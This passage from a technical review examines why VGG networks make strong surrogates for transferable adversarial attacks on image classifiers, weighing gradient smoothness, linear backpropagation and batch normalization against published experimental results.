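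This work does not single out VGG as smooth. The title of the 2017 paper *The Shattered Gradients Problem: If ResNets Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* presents ResNets as the remedy, which if anything suggests that a plain chain of layers, such as VGG, would have noisier gradients.

To remove the noise, Wu, Zhu and colleagues add random noise to the image $m$ times and average the gradients of the noisy copies:

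$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(x+\xi_i), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A simple model shows why this could help. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a shared direction $s$ and a noise vector $n$ that is perpendicular to $s$ and independent from copy to copy. Averaging leaves $s$ unchanged but divides the expected squared length of the noise by $m$, so the cosine between $G$ and $s$ is about

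$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2/m}}$$

If the noise is three times as long as $s$, the cosine is 0.32 for a single gradient and 0.83 for an average of 20.

Measurements on 5,000 ImageNet images are consistent with this account. The cosine between the surrogate's averaged gradient and the target's gradient rose steadily with the number of copies, both with VGG-13-BN as the surrogate for VGG-16-BN and with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate for VGG-13-BN. For one photograph of a table lamp, the team also split ResNet-34's gradient into the averaged direction and the remainder. A small step along either one fooled ResNet-34. DenseNet-121's prediction changed after a small step along the averaged direction, but not after a large step along the remainder.

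They then compared attacks at a budget of 15. The ordinary attack took 100 steps of I-FGSM, and the averaged attack took five steps with 20 noisy copies each, so both computed 100 gradients per image. Each cell below gives the transfer rate without and with averaging.

| Surrogate | Target: DenseNet-121 | Target: ResNet-152 | Target: ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13-BN | 24.1% → 49.2% | 14.3% → 33.5% | 25.1% → 54.1% |
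| VGG-19-BN | 27.1% → 57.5% | 16.7% → 41.6% | 27.6% → 60.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 51.5% → 76.4% | 46.5% → 73.1% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 52.5% → 81.3% | – | 57.2% → 85.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | – | 50.1% → 80.6% | 59.9% → 87.2% |

Averaging doubled VGG-13-BN's success rate against DenseNet-121, but the rate was still 27 percentage points below ResNet-34's, the same gap as before averaging. Percentage points can be misleading when one rate starts much higher than the other, but the odds of success also rose by a similar factor, roughly tripling for both surrogates. Across the whole table, averaging multiplied the odds by 3.0 to 4.1 for the VGG-BNs and by 3.0 to 4.6 for the other surrogates.

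Noisy gradients therefore don't seem to explain why VGG-BN is a weaker surrogate than a ResNet. If they did, averaging would have closed part of the gap. However, the best noise level varied with the surrogate, at about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. The experiment used 15 throughout, so a different level might have suited the VGG-BNs better.

Averaging also helps only when the surrogate and target share a gradient direction that it can uncover. With LeNet, a small early network that reached only 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaging raised the attack's success rate against ResNet-20 from 30.8% to 31.7%, whereas with a DenseNet surrogate the rate rose from 92.9% to 99.0%.

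### Measuring how fast the gradient changes

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, provide a direct measure of smoothness. Local gradient similarity is the average cosine between a network's gradient at an image and its gradient at a slightly perturbed copy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\nu}\left[\frac{\nabla_x J(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x J(x+\nu,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x,y)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_x J(x+\nu,y)\rVert}\right]$$

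Here $\nu$ is usually Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. A value of 1 means the gradient keeps its direction, and a value near 0 means the two directions are almost unrelated.

In a network with ReLUs, much of the change comes from ReLUs switching on or off. Consider a function of two inputs:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1) + 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$$

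At the point $(1, -0.1)$, the second ReLU is off and the gradient is $(2, 0)$. At $(1, 0.1)$, it is on and the gradient is $(2, 3)$. The cosine between these two gradients is 0.55, although the points are only 0.2 apart.

Benz and colleagues varied several design and training choices to see which ones affect local gradient similarity.

| Change | Effect on local gradient similarity |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | slightly higher |
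| More layers | slightly lower |
| Leaky ReLU, which lets a small negative signal through | no visible change |
| SELU, a curved alternative to ReLU | slightly higher, with lower accuracy |
| Adam optimizer | slightly higher |
| More weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | higher early in training, slightly lower at the end |
| Higher initial learning rate | higher early in training, lower at the end |
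| No skip connections, ResNet-20 | almost none |
| No skip connections, ResNet-56 | large early in training, marginal at the end |

Of the factors studied, only normalization had a large effect, which the next section covers. VGG-16 is shallower than ResNet-50, which should make its gradient slightly smoother. Its lack of skip connections should make almost no difference. Skip connections could also matter through the weights that a network learns with them, but in the ResNet-56 result, any such effect hardly shows up in this measure by the end of training.

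No study in this section, including that of Benz and colleagues, compared a VGG with a ResNet on local gradient similarity. The measure also uses noise of only 2.6, well below the usual budgets of 8 and 16, so a network could score highly even if its gradient changes direction a lot within the budget.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Ravikumar and colleagues, who found that PGD made longer perturbations on plain VGG-11 than on ResNet-18 at the same budget, with VGG-11-BN in between. This fits the idea that VGG's gradient is more stable from step to step, but it is only weak evidence because VGG-11 is also shallower than ResNet-18 and perturbation length can vary for other reasons.

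VGG's layers give no clear reason to expect a smoother gradient either. Every path through VGG-19 passes through 18 ReLUs and five max-pooling layers, each of which can switch as the image changes. ResNet-50 has 49 ReLUs, but a path that takes every skip connection passes through only 17 of them, and the network has only one max-pooling layer.

### Linear backpropagation

If linearity helps transfer, a more linear surrogate should produce better attacks. Guo and colleagues first tested this on their CIFAR-10 VGG-19-BN by removing all the ReLUs in its last two blocks. This made the network less accurate, so they also trained the modified network further. These tests led to the method from the previous section, linear backpropagation, which ignores those ReLUs only in the backward pass.

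The table shows results at a budget of about 8. The first column is a white-box attack on the original VGG-19, and the other two are transfer attacks on a wide ResNet.

| Gradient used | FGSM on VGG-19 itself | FGSM on wide ResNet | I-FGSM on wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7% | 39.5% | 64.3% |
| ReLUs removed, no further training | 45.0% | 28.7% | 76.7% |
| ReLUs removed, best point in further training | 82.3% | 55.4% | 91.4% |
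| ReLUs ignored only in the backward pass | 92.5% | 55.6% | 91.6% |

Removing the ReLUs without retraining helped I-FGSM but hurt FGSM. Guo and colleagues explain that a surrogate with poor predictions also has gradients unlike those of other networks. Too much further training reduced transfer again, which they attribute to overfitting. Linear backpropagation matched the best retrained network without any retraining. A VGG-19 that they trained from scratch without those ReLUs also transferred better than the original, so the benefit does not depend on combining an ordinary forward pass with an altered backward one.

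The function $f$ from above shows how following a deliberately wrong gradient can increase $f$ more than following the true one. At $(1, -0.1)$, $f$ equals 2. The true gradient is $(2, 0)$, so an FGSM step of 0.2 changes only the first input and reaches $(1.2, -0.1)$, where $f = 2.4$. Linear backpropagation treats the second ReLU as on and gives $(2, 3)$, so the same step reaches $(1.2, 0.1)$, where $f = 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.7$. With a step of 0.05, the second ReLU would stay off and both gradients would give 2.1. Linear backpropagation helps only when the step is large enough to switch some ReLUs on.

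The white-box column suggests something similar happens in the real network. For a small enough step, no direction raises the loss faster than the true gradient. Yet at a budget of 8, one step along the altered gradient fooled VGG-19 on 92.5% of images, compared with 66.7% for one step along the true gradient. This VGG is evidently far from linear over the distance an attack covers.

Guo and colleagues ran the same comparison with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The averages below are for PGD attacks on the five targets that both surrogates share.

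| Budget | VGG-19-BN, ordinary | VGG-19-BN, linear | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27.9% | 46.4% | 33.9% | 47.2% |
| 8 | 61.0% | 84.1% | 64.7% | 78.3% |
| 16 | 86.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 91.5% |

Without linear backpropagation, VGG-19-BN is a weaker surrogate than ResNet-18 at every perturbation budget. It gains more from the method, however, and becomes the stronger surrogate at budgets of 8 and 16. One would expect it to gain less if its gradient were already the more linear of the two. The comparison is not perfectly even, because on residual networks Guo and colleagues also rescale the gradient through each block to keep enough of it on the skip connections.

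### Softer gradients through ReLU and max-pooling

Ignoring a ReLU completely can also mislead the attacker. For example, the function $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 3\,\mathrm{relu}(-x-5)$ has a gradient of 2 at $x = 1$. The input to the second ReLU is $-6$ there, so a small step cannot switch it on. Linear backpropagation counts the second term anyway and gives $2 - 3 = -1$, so the attacker moves in the wrong direction.

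Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, propose a compromise, the Backward Propagation Attack. It leaves the surrogate's predictions unchanged but replaces the derivative of each affected ReLU, which is normally 0 or 1, with a smooth curve:

$$s(z)\big(1 + z(1 - s(z))\big), \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This derivative is 0.93 at $z = 1$, 0.45 at $z = -0.1$ and $-0.01$ at $z = -6$, so a ReLU that is nearly on still contributes to the gradient, while one that is far from switching on contributes very little. In both small examples, the derivative gives the attacker the right direction.

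The attack softens max-pooling in a similar way. Normally, the gradient passes only to the largest value in each square, so three of the four values in a 2-by-2 square receive nothing. The attack divides the gradient among all of them with a softmax:

$$\frac{e^{t z_i}}{\sum_j e^{t z_j}}$$

Wang, Tong and He set $t$ to 1 for VGG-19, so the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 receive shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. They set $t$ to 10 for ResNet-50, which gives the largest value almost the entire share unless another is very close.

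They tested both surrogates on 5,000 ImageNet images with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8. The table shows five of the targets. BPA stands for Backward Propagation Attack.

| Target | VGG-19: PGD | linear | BPA | ResNet-50: PGD | linear | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 25.8% | 27.6% | 48.0% | 36.9% | 59.3% | 70.7% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 32.2% | 34.4% | 58.2% | 36.1% | 59.7% | 68.9% |
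| SENet | 13.8% | 15.1% | 31.4% | 17.1% | 33.7% | 42.0% |
| PNASNet | 13.2% | 14.2% | 34.1% | 13.5% | 22.7% | 32.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 12.5% | 13.5% | 26.2% | 16.3% | 27.2% | 35.4% |

BPA nearly doubled the success of both surrogates, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, against DenseNet. VGG-19 did worse than ResNet-50 on all five targets with ordinary PGD, and with BPA it did better only on PNASNet. The paper does not specify whether this VGG-19 has batch normalization, so its weaker results are hard to compare with the earlier ones for plain VGG.

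Softening max-pooling might matter more for VGG-19, which has five max-pooling layers, than for ResNet-50, which has one. Wang, Tong and He tested softening the ReLUs and softening the max-pooling separately only on ResNet-50. Against DenseNet, softening only the ReLUs raised the success rate from 36.9% to 62.8%, and softening only the max-pooling layer raised it to 44.7%.

In a targeted attack with the logit loss and 300 steps, BPA raised VGG-19's success rate as a surrogate from 3.8% to 19.4% against DenseNet and from 5.1% to 23.3% against PNASNet. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the rates rose from 4.5% to 23.8% and from 1.6% to 14.7%, respectively. VGG-19 is much closer to ResNet-50 here than in the targeted experiments of Zhao and colleagues, and it does better against PNASNet.

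Wang, Tong and He's results for linear backpropagation on VGG-19 conflict with those of Guo and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with PGD and a budget of 8, Guo and colleagues found that it raised success against a wide ResNet from 74.9% to 95.4%. Wang, Tong and He report a rise from 65.9% to only 67.9%, and 74.4% for their own method. They also found that linear backpropagation slightly weakened most targeted attacks from VGG-19. They suggest that the method can adjust only the ReLUs in a network without skip connections, which may make the gradient imprecise. This cannot fully explain the conflict, because Guo and colleagues' VGG-19 has no skip connections either. Guo and colleagues also found that success depends on the layer where linear backpropagation begins, so different settings may be responsible. The size of the benefit for VGG is therefore uncertain.

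Even on ResNet-50, more linearity does not always improve transfer. Wang, Tong and He randomly replaced zeros in the max-pooling derivative with ones. Replacing 30% of the zeros raised the success rate of a momentum attack against DenseNet from 51.3% to 57.2%, but replacing all of them lowered it to 48.3%.

### Smoothness without a shared direction

The experiments so far changed how the attacker computes the gradient, but one can also train a smoother surrogate. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet surrogates in several ways. They measured the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, and the curvature of the surrogate's loss, defined as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $H$ of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels.

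Curvature affects how similar nearby gradients are, because a small perturbation $\nu$ changes the gradient by about $H\nu$, where $H$ is the Hessian. If that change is at most half as long as the original gradient, the cosine between the old and new gradients is at least about 0.87.

Low curvature and gradient similarity to the target can conflict. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial images, kept lowering the surrogate's curvature as the training budget grew, but it also made the surrogate's gradient less similar to the target's. Transfer therefore improved with a small training budget and declined with a large one. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on adversarial images shifts the data away from what ordinary networks are trained on, so the surrogate learns something different.

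Other training methods show that the smoothest surrogate is not always the best. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, with ResNet-50 as the target and an attack budget of 4.

| How the surrogate was trained | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.3% |
| Penalty on the size of the input gradient | 62.3% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks weights whose neighbours also work well | 76.1% |
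| Label smoothing, which trains on less certain labels | 33.4% |

Penalizing the input gradient gave a much smoother loss than sharpness-aware minimization, but attacks transferred better from networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization because their gradients were more like those of other networks. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the order of transfer was mostly reversed. Combining sharpness-aware minimization with a penalty on the input gradients gave the best surrogates.

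Label smoothing reduced curvature and made transfer much worse, but this may not count against smoothness, because curvature depends on the scale of the loss. Dividing a network's loss by ten would also divide the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian by ten, but would not change the signs of its gradient or, therefore, its FGSM perturbations. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower curvature under label smoothing to smaller gradients, so the gradient's direction may not have become any more stable. Local gradient similarity avoids this problem because it is a cosine, which does not depend on the gradient's length.

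*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) also connects lower curvature with better transfer, using surrogates saved partway through training. On CIFAR-10, I-FGSM images made on a partly trained ResNet-18 cut GoogLeNet's accuracy to 5.6%, compared with 35.4% for images made on the fully trained one. The effect was smaller on ImageNet, where a momentum attack cut DenseNet-121's accuracy to 12.6% with a partly trained ResNet-18 and to 15.1% with the fully trained one. Neither Miller and Vosoughi nor Zhang and colleagues used a VGG as a surrogate in these experiments.

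### Is VGG's gradient unusually smooth?

The link between smoothness and transfer is well supported, because several different ways of smoothing the surrogate's gradient improve attacks, provided that it still resembles the target's gradient. The evidence that VGG has smoother gradients is much weaker. If VGG's ordinary gradient were unusually linear, these methods should help a VGG less than a ResNet. But VGGs gained about as much as ResNets from gradient averaging, and VGG-19-BN gained more than ResNet-18 from linear backpropagation.

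However, those two experiments used VGG-BN surrogates, and plain VGG is the version that usually ranks first. It could have a smoother gradient than both VGG-BN and the ResNets. One could test this by attacking the same images from plain VGG-16, VGG-16-BN and ResNet-50, with and without gradient averaging, and measuring local gradient similarity on all three. If plain VGG leads because its gradient is smoother, averaging should help the other two more and shrink its lead. If the lead stays the same, it more likely comes from the direction of VGG's gradient than from its smoothness.

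## The view that missing batch normalization explains it

Plain VGG was usually among the best surrogates in the early comparisons, and VGG-BN was the worst in the one study that used only that version. If batch normalization makes a network a worse surrogate, VGG's advantage comes from its age, since later families rely on batch normalization and the original VGG does not use it.

Benz and colleagues propose that normalization makes training easier, which lets a network learn brittle patterns it would otherwise miss. A perturbation made on such a network would mostly disrupt those patterns, so it would have less effect on a target that relies on other patterns.

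### Robust and non-robust features

Benz and colleagues borrow a distinction from Ilyas and colleagues (2019). Take two classes with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and let a feature be any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees on average after the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker may use:

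$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. Suppose a feature adds up half of an image's pixel values, subtracts the other half and divides by the total number of values. If it averages 3 for one class and $-3$ for the other, it helps tell them apart. But a perturbation with a budget of 8 can shift it from 3 to $-5$, which indicates the wrong class. If the averages were 20 and $-20$, the same perturbation would only lower the feature from 20 to 12, which still indicates the right class.

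Relying on non-robust features does not by itself make a network a poor surrogate. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these features are in the training data, where any network can learn them, and a perturbation that reverses a widely shared feature should transfer well. The explanation therefore works only if networks with batch normalization also rely on features that are less widely shared.

Benz and colleagues have some evidence for this view from VGG-16. They changed an image of one class until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to an image of another class, then tested whether other versions of VGG-16 recognized the new class. Three of these versions used instance, layer or group normalization, which compute the mean and variance over different sets of activations than batch normalization does. On average, these three recognized 72.9% of the images made with plain VGG-16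 and 54.7% of those made with VGG-16-BN, the version with batch normalization. The experiment didn't limit how much an image could change, so it measures how widely networks share the learned features rather than how well an attack transfers.

Normalization also affects how useful VGG's features are for comparing images. *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (2023) ranked 14 pretrained networks on four tasks that use a network's internal activations to measure how similar two images are. Plain VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19 had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.1, while VGG-16-BN averaged 9.1. AlexNet, which also lacks batch normalization, had an average rank of about 8, so something else about VGG must matter too.

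### Robustness with and without normalization

If normalization makes a network rely more on non-robust features, it should also make the network easier to fool in a white-box attack. Benz and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with 20 steps of PGD. They limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For a 224×224 image, this is a typical change of about 0.16 out of 255 per pixel value.

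| Network | Clean accuracy without normalization | Clean accuracy with it | Accuracy under attack without normalization | Accuracy under attack with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 73.4% | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 74.2% | 16.5% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 66.5% | 70.5% | 30.4% | 16.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.6% | 76.5% | 28.0% | 19.5% |

Batch normalization raised clean accuracy in all four networks but lowered their accuracy under attack. Instance, layer and group normalization also lowered accuracy under attack on ImageNet, so the effect does not depend on averaging over a batch.

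The result reverses under a one-step attack. With FGSM at a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 kept 51.3% accuracy with batch normalization and 23.3% without it. Benz and colleagues had expected this, because a normalized network's gradient is unreliable over a single large step.

Their measurements of local gradient similarity, the cosine between the gradients at an image and at a slightly perturbed copy, support this account. Throughout ordinary training, the similarity was lower with batch normalization, whether they perturbed the copy with Gaussian noise, uniform noise, FGSM or PGD. The drop also appeared in ResNets trained on ImageNet. The drop does not seem to be a side effect of better accuracy, because Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights so that a ResNet can train without normalization, gave almost the same clean accuracy as batch normalization but a higher local gradient similarity.

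This is relevant to the smoothness explanation because it gives a reason to expect plain VGG to have smoother gradients than VGG-BN, though not necessarily smoother than a ResNet's.

*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) offers a different explanation of the white-box result. Adversarial images shift the inputs to the normalization layers, so the mean and variance stored during training no longer fit them. The extra vulnerability disappeared when the layers used the mean and variance of the test batch instead. If this explanation is right, the white-box results are weaker evidence about which features a network has learned. But it concerns the network under attack, and it does not explain why perturbations made on a normalized network should fail on other networks.

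### Learning from non-robust features alone

Training networks on images in which only non-robust features predict the label tests the mechanism more directly. Benz and colleagues made such a dataset from CIFAR-10 by perturbing each image until a ResNet-50 assigned it a randomly chosen class, then labeling it with that class. A person would still see the original object, which is unrelated to the new label.

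A ResNet-18 with batch normalization began to learn from these images after about 25 passes through the data. The same network without normalization stayed at 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. This fits the mechanism, but ResNets without normalization are hard to train anyway, and a different learning rate or initialization might have helped.

Results on another dataset partly address that objection. Each image's robust features pointed to one class and its non-robust features to another, so the network's predictions on ordinary images showed which kind it had learned. The normalized ResNet-18 learned the robust features first, and its accuracy based on them peaked at around 80%, but it lost most of this accuracy as it switched to the non-robust features. The unnormalized ResNet-18 ignored the non-robust features throughout, although it did learn the robust ones.

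Batch normalization may shift the balance towards non-robust features, but Benz and colleagues' conclusion that it is crucial for learning them is too strong for VGG. Under PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255, plain VGG-19 keeps only 2.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.7% for VGG-19-BN, so it must rely heavily on non-robust features too. The ResNet-50 that supplied the non-robust features probably also had batch normalization, and its features may be easier for another normalized ResNet to learn.

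### Transfer between VGG networks

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) point out in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that the VGG family is well suited to isolating the effect of batch normalization on transfer. VGG's design developed independently of batch normalization, so one can add the normalization layers without changing anything else, whereas ResNets developed together with it.

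The ImageNet transfer test used pretrained VGGs from PyTorch's library and applied ten steps of I-FGSM to 2,048 validation images. The surrogate was always VGG-11, with or without batch normalization. The table shows how many images the target still classified correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Target | Plain VGG-11 as surrogate | VGG-11-BN as surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
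| Plain VGG-13 | 37.8% | 58.2% | 20.4 |
| Plain VGG-16 | 43.8% | 61.6% | 17.8 |
| Plain VGG-19 | 47.9% | 64.4% | 16.5 |
| VGG-13-BN | 42.9% | 45.0% | 2.1 |
| VGG-16-BN | 49.6% | 54.1% | 4.5 |
| VGG-19-BN | 53.8% | 58.7% | 4.9 |

The paper's text gives differences of 16.5 to 20.4 points for plain targets and 2.1 to 4.9 points for normalized ones. These are differences between the two surrogates, not drops from clean accuracy. The text attributes the smaller range to matching a normalized surrogate to a normalized target, but plain VGG-11 is the stronger surrogate in all six rows, even where the target, like VGG-11-BN, uses batch normalization.

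One can separate the strength of the surrogate from the benefit of a match. Let $s$ be the extra strength of plain VGG-11, and let $m$ be the benefit of having surrogate and target agree on whether they use normalization. If $m$ is the same for both kinds of target, the average differences give

$$s + m = 18.2, \qquad s - m = 3.8$$

so $s = 11.0$ and $m = 7.2$. By this estimate, plain VGG-11 is the better surrogate by 11 percentage points, and a match is worth another 7.

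The perturbations were small. Ten steps of 0.005 can move a pixel by at most 0.05, which is about 3 out of 255 on the pixel scale from $-2$ to 2 that the paper's other ImageNet attacks use. Plain VGG's advantage over VGG-BN therefore does not depend on large perturbations.

The benefit of a match between surrogate and target may also explain why, in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021), attacks made with ResNets and DenseNets, both families that use batch normalization, fooled VGG-BN more easily than plain VGG. The paper concludes instead that batch normalization makes a target more vulnerable. Galloway and colleagues found the same pattern with VGG-11-BN as the surrogate, but with plain VGG-11, the normalized targets were harder to fool by 5 to 6 points. The normalized targets' higher clean accuracy accounts for about 2 of those points.

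### VGG-19 and ResNet-50 with and without normalization

Galloway and colleagues did not test ResNets as surrogates, so their results cannot show whether normalization explains VGG's rank against other families. That requires testing both families with and without batch normalization, which Benz and colleagues did on ImageNet with VGG-19 and ResNet-50. Their averages include targets from the VGG and ResNet families, and often the surrogate itself, so the table below gives I-FGSM transfer rates for only the three targets that belong to neither family.

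| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19-BN | 49.5% | 58.8% | 20.1% | 42.8% |
| Plain VGG-19 | 65.7% | 77.6% | 32.1% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 with normalization | 80.1% | 73.4% | 34.2% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-50 without normalization | 94.3% | 94.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |

For plain VGG-19, for example, the mean is

$$\frac{65.7 + 77.6 + 32.1}{3} = 58.5$$

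They repeated the experiment with three variants of I-FGSM. The momentum attack carries part of each gradient over to the next step, the diverse-input attack randomly resizes and pads the image before each step, and the translation-invariant attack smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels. These are the means over the same three targets:

| Attack | VGG-19-BN | Plain VGG-19 | Gain | ResNet-50 with normalization | ResNet-50 without | Gain |
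|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 42.8% | 58.5% | 15.7 | 62.6% | 86.9% | 24.4 |
| Momentum | 57.4% | 69.2% | 11.8 | 74.2% | 90.0% | 15.9 |
| Diverse-input | 57.4% | 65.8% | 8.5 | 84.1% | 96.1% | 12.0 |
| Translation-invariant | 53.1% | 63.6% | 10.5 | 66.6% | 89.3% | 22.7 |

Removing normalization makes both networks better surrogates under every attack. This may explain much of VGG-BN's poor result in the experiment of Wu, Zhu and colleagues, which also used VGGs from PyTorch's library. Under I-FGSM, VGG-19-BN trails the normalized ResNet-50 by 20 points, while plain VGG-19 trails it by only 4.

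But missing normalization does not make VGG a stronger surrogate than ResNet. ResNet-50 gains more than VGG-19 from losing its normalization, so its lead under I-FGSM is 28 points without normalization, compared with 20 points with it. Accuracy cannot explain the 28-point lead, because the unnormalized networks are almost equally accurate, at 71.6% for ResNet-50 and 72.4% for VGG-19. The unnormalized ResNet-50 still has its skip connections, which is further evidence that they do not prevent a network from being a strong surrogate.

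Plain VGG-19 does not clearly beat even the ordinary ResNet-50 here. It does better against MobileNet-v2, slightly worse against Inception-v3 and much worse against DenseNet-121. ResNet-50 has the higher I-FGSM mean only because of DenseNet-121. Without that target, the means would be 54.9% for plain VGG-19 and 53.8% for ResNet-50. DenseNets may have more in common with ResNets than with VGGs. Under the diverse-input attack, however, the ordinary ResNet-50 leads on all three targets, by an average of 18 points.

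The description of these tests gives no perturbation budget, so the transfer rates are hard to compare with those of other studies. The four surrogates may also have produced perturbations of different sizes, which could account for a little of the gain.

### The same comparison on CIFAR-10

Benz and colleagues compared VGG-16 with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the missing batch normalization explains much more. The table gives the mean transfer rate over AlexNet and a DenseNet, the only two of the six targets outside both families.

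| Surrogate | I-FGSM | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16-BN | 55.2% | 62.8% |
| Plain VGG-16 | 68.8% | 70.7% |
| ResNet-18 with normalization | 52.4% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-18 without normalization | 69.9% | 70.9% |

The usual comparison is between plain VGG and a ResNet with batch normalization. In this comparison, plain VGG-16 leads by 16 points under I-FGSM and by 12 under the momentum attack. The lead disappears when the ResNet also has no batch normalization. Diverse-input and translation-invariant attacks show the same pattern.

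The similar results for the two unnormalized networks are weak evidence that they transfer equally well. Both fool the DenseNet on about 98% of images under I-FGSM, which leaves little room for a difference, and AlexNet is the only other target. The effect of normalization is still clear, because the normalized surrogates fool the DenseNet on only 80% to 82% of images.

The lack of batch normalization could account for all of VGG-16's lead over an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it brings VGG-19 close to an ordinary ResNet-50 under most of the attacks but not ahead of it, so it does not explain why plain VGGs led the ResNets in the ImageNet comparisons by Liu and colleagues and Su and colleagues. Those studies used different weights, and other properties of the networks or their training may have added to VGG's advantage.

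### Do robust features explain the ImageNet ranking?

The idea behind the explanation may hold up better than its application to VGG. If reliance on robust features makes a strong surrogate, the networks that best resist white-box attacks should also be the best surrogates. With the Euclidean limit of 0.25, accuracy under PGD is 28.0% for the unnormalized ResNet-50, 19.5% for the normalized one, 16.5% for plain VGG-19 and 6.9% for VGG-19-BN, and the four networks rank in the same order as surrogates. Under the per-pixel budget of 1, however, plain VGG-19 is as robust as the unnormalized ResNet-50 (both 2.2%) and more robust than the normalized one (0.5%), so the pattern depends on the measure of robustness.

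Adversarial training pushes a network away from non-robust features but leaves its normalization in place, so it provides a separate test. Benz and colleagues used I-FGSM to attack two adversarially trained ResNet-50s with batch normalization. The attacks transferred to the same three ImageNet targets at mean rates of 97.7% and 95.1%, compared with 86.9% for the ResNet-50 without normalization. A network with batch normalization can therefore be an excellent surrogate. What the network learns seems to matter more, and on this evidence training can change that at least as much as removing normalization does.

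### How the unnormalized ResNet-50 was trained

The strongest evidence against the VGG explanation comes from a single ResNet-50, and it is unclear how Benz and colleagues trained it. They took their ImageNet VGGs from PyTorch's library but trained the ResNets themselves, with "the same parameters" as He and colleagues, so the two families differ in training as well as in design. They do not mention any further changes for the versions without normalization.

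Deep ResNets without normalization usually need special treatment. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier initialization schemes in which each residual block starts out passing its input through almost unchanged. Benz and colleagues used one such scheme, Fixup, in their experiments on gradient similarity, but do not say whether they used it for the ImageNet ResNet-50. If they did, the initialization could itself have affected transfer.

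The unnormalized ResNet-50 was also about five percentage points less accurate after training than the normalized one. It may have fitted the data less completely, and partly trained networks can be better surrogates than fully trained ones, so some of its 24-point gain under I-FGSM might come from incomplete training rather than missing normalization. This is less of a concern for the VGG comparison because plain VGG-19 is only about two points less accurate than VGG-19-BN.

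### Networks designed to do without normalization

Newer networks allow a fairer test. The normalizer-free ResNets of Brock and colleagues (2021) reach about the same ImageNet accuracy as ordinary ones. They normalize the weights of each layer instead of its activations:

$$\hat{W}_{i,j} = \gamma\,\frac{W_{i,j} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt{N}}$$

Each row $i$ holds the $N$ weights that produce one output channel, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that row, and $\gamma$ is a fixed number. The calculation uses no batch statistics. It keeps the average activation from drifting as the signal passes through the network, which stabilizes training.

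Benz and colleagues suggested normalizer-free networks as a subject for future work on transfer. A year later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied the robustness of these networks, but as a defence rather than for transfer. They trained ResNet-50s on a mixture of clean and adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 8. The normalizer-free version reached 74.1% accuracy on clean images and 22.5% under PGD attack, compared with 59.3% and 13.6% for the version with batch normalization. In a smaller ResNet-26, the normalizer-free version's predictions also changed less under attack than those of the version with batch normalization.

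These results agree with the white-box findings of Benz and colleagues, but they do not show whether normalizer-free networks are good surrogates, because the study's black-box attacks query the target and use no surrogate. Adversarial training also changes which features a network learns, so even a transfer test with these networks would not isolate the effect of normalization. An ordinarily trained normalizer-free ResNet-50 would allow a better test, since it should nearly match the accuracy of its normalized counterpart.

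VGG-BN's weakness may matter less to an attacker who combines several surrogates. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses several kinds of network together as surrogates, including an adversarially trained convolutional network and networks related to transformers. Replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 in this group with VGG-19-BN, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121 made little difference to the success rate. The other surrogates probably compensate for much of VGG-BN's weakness.

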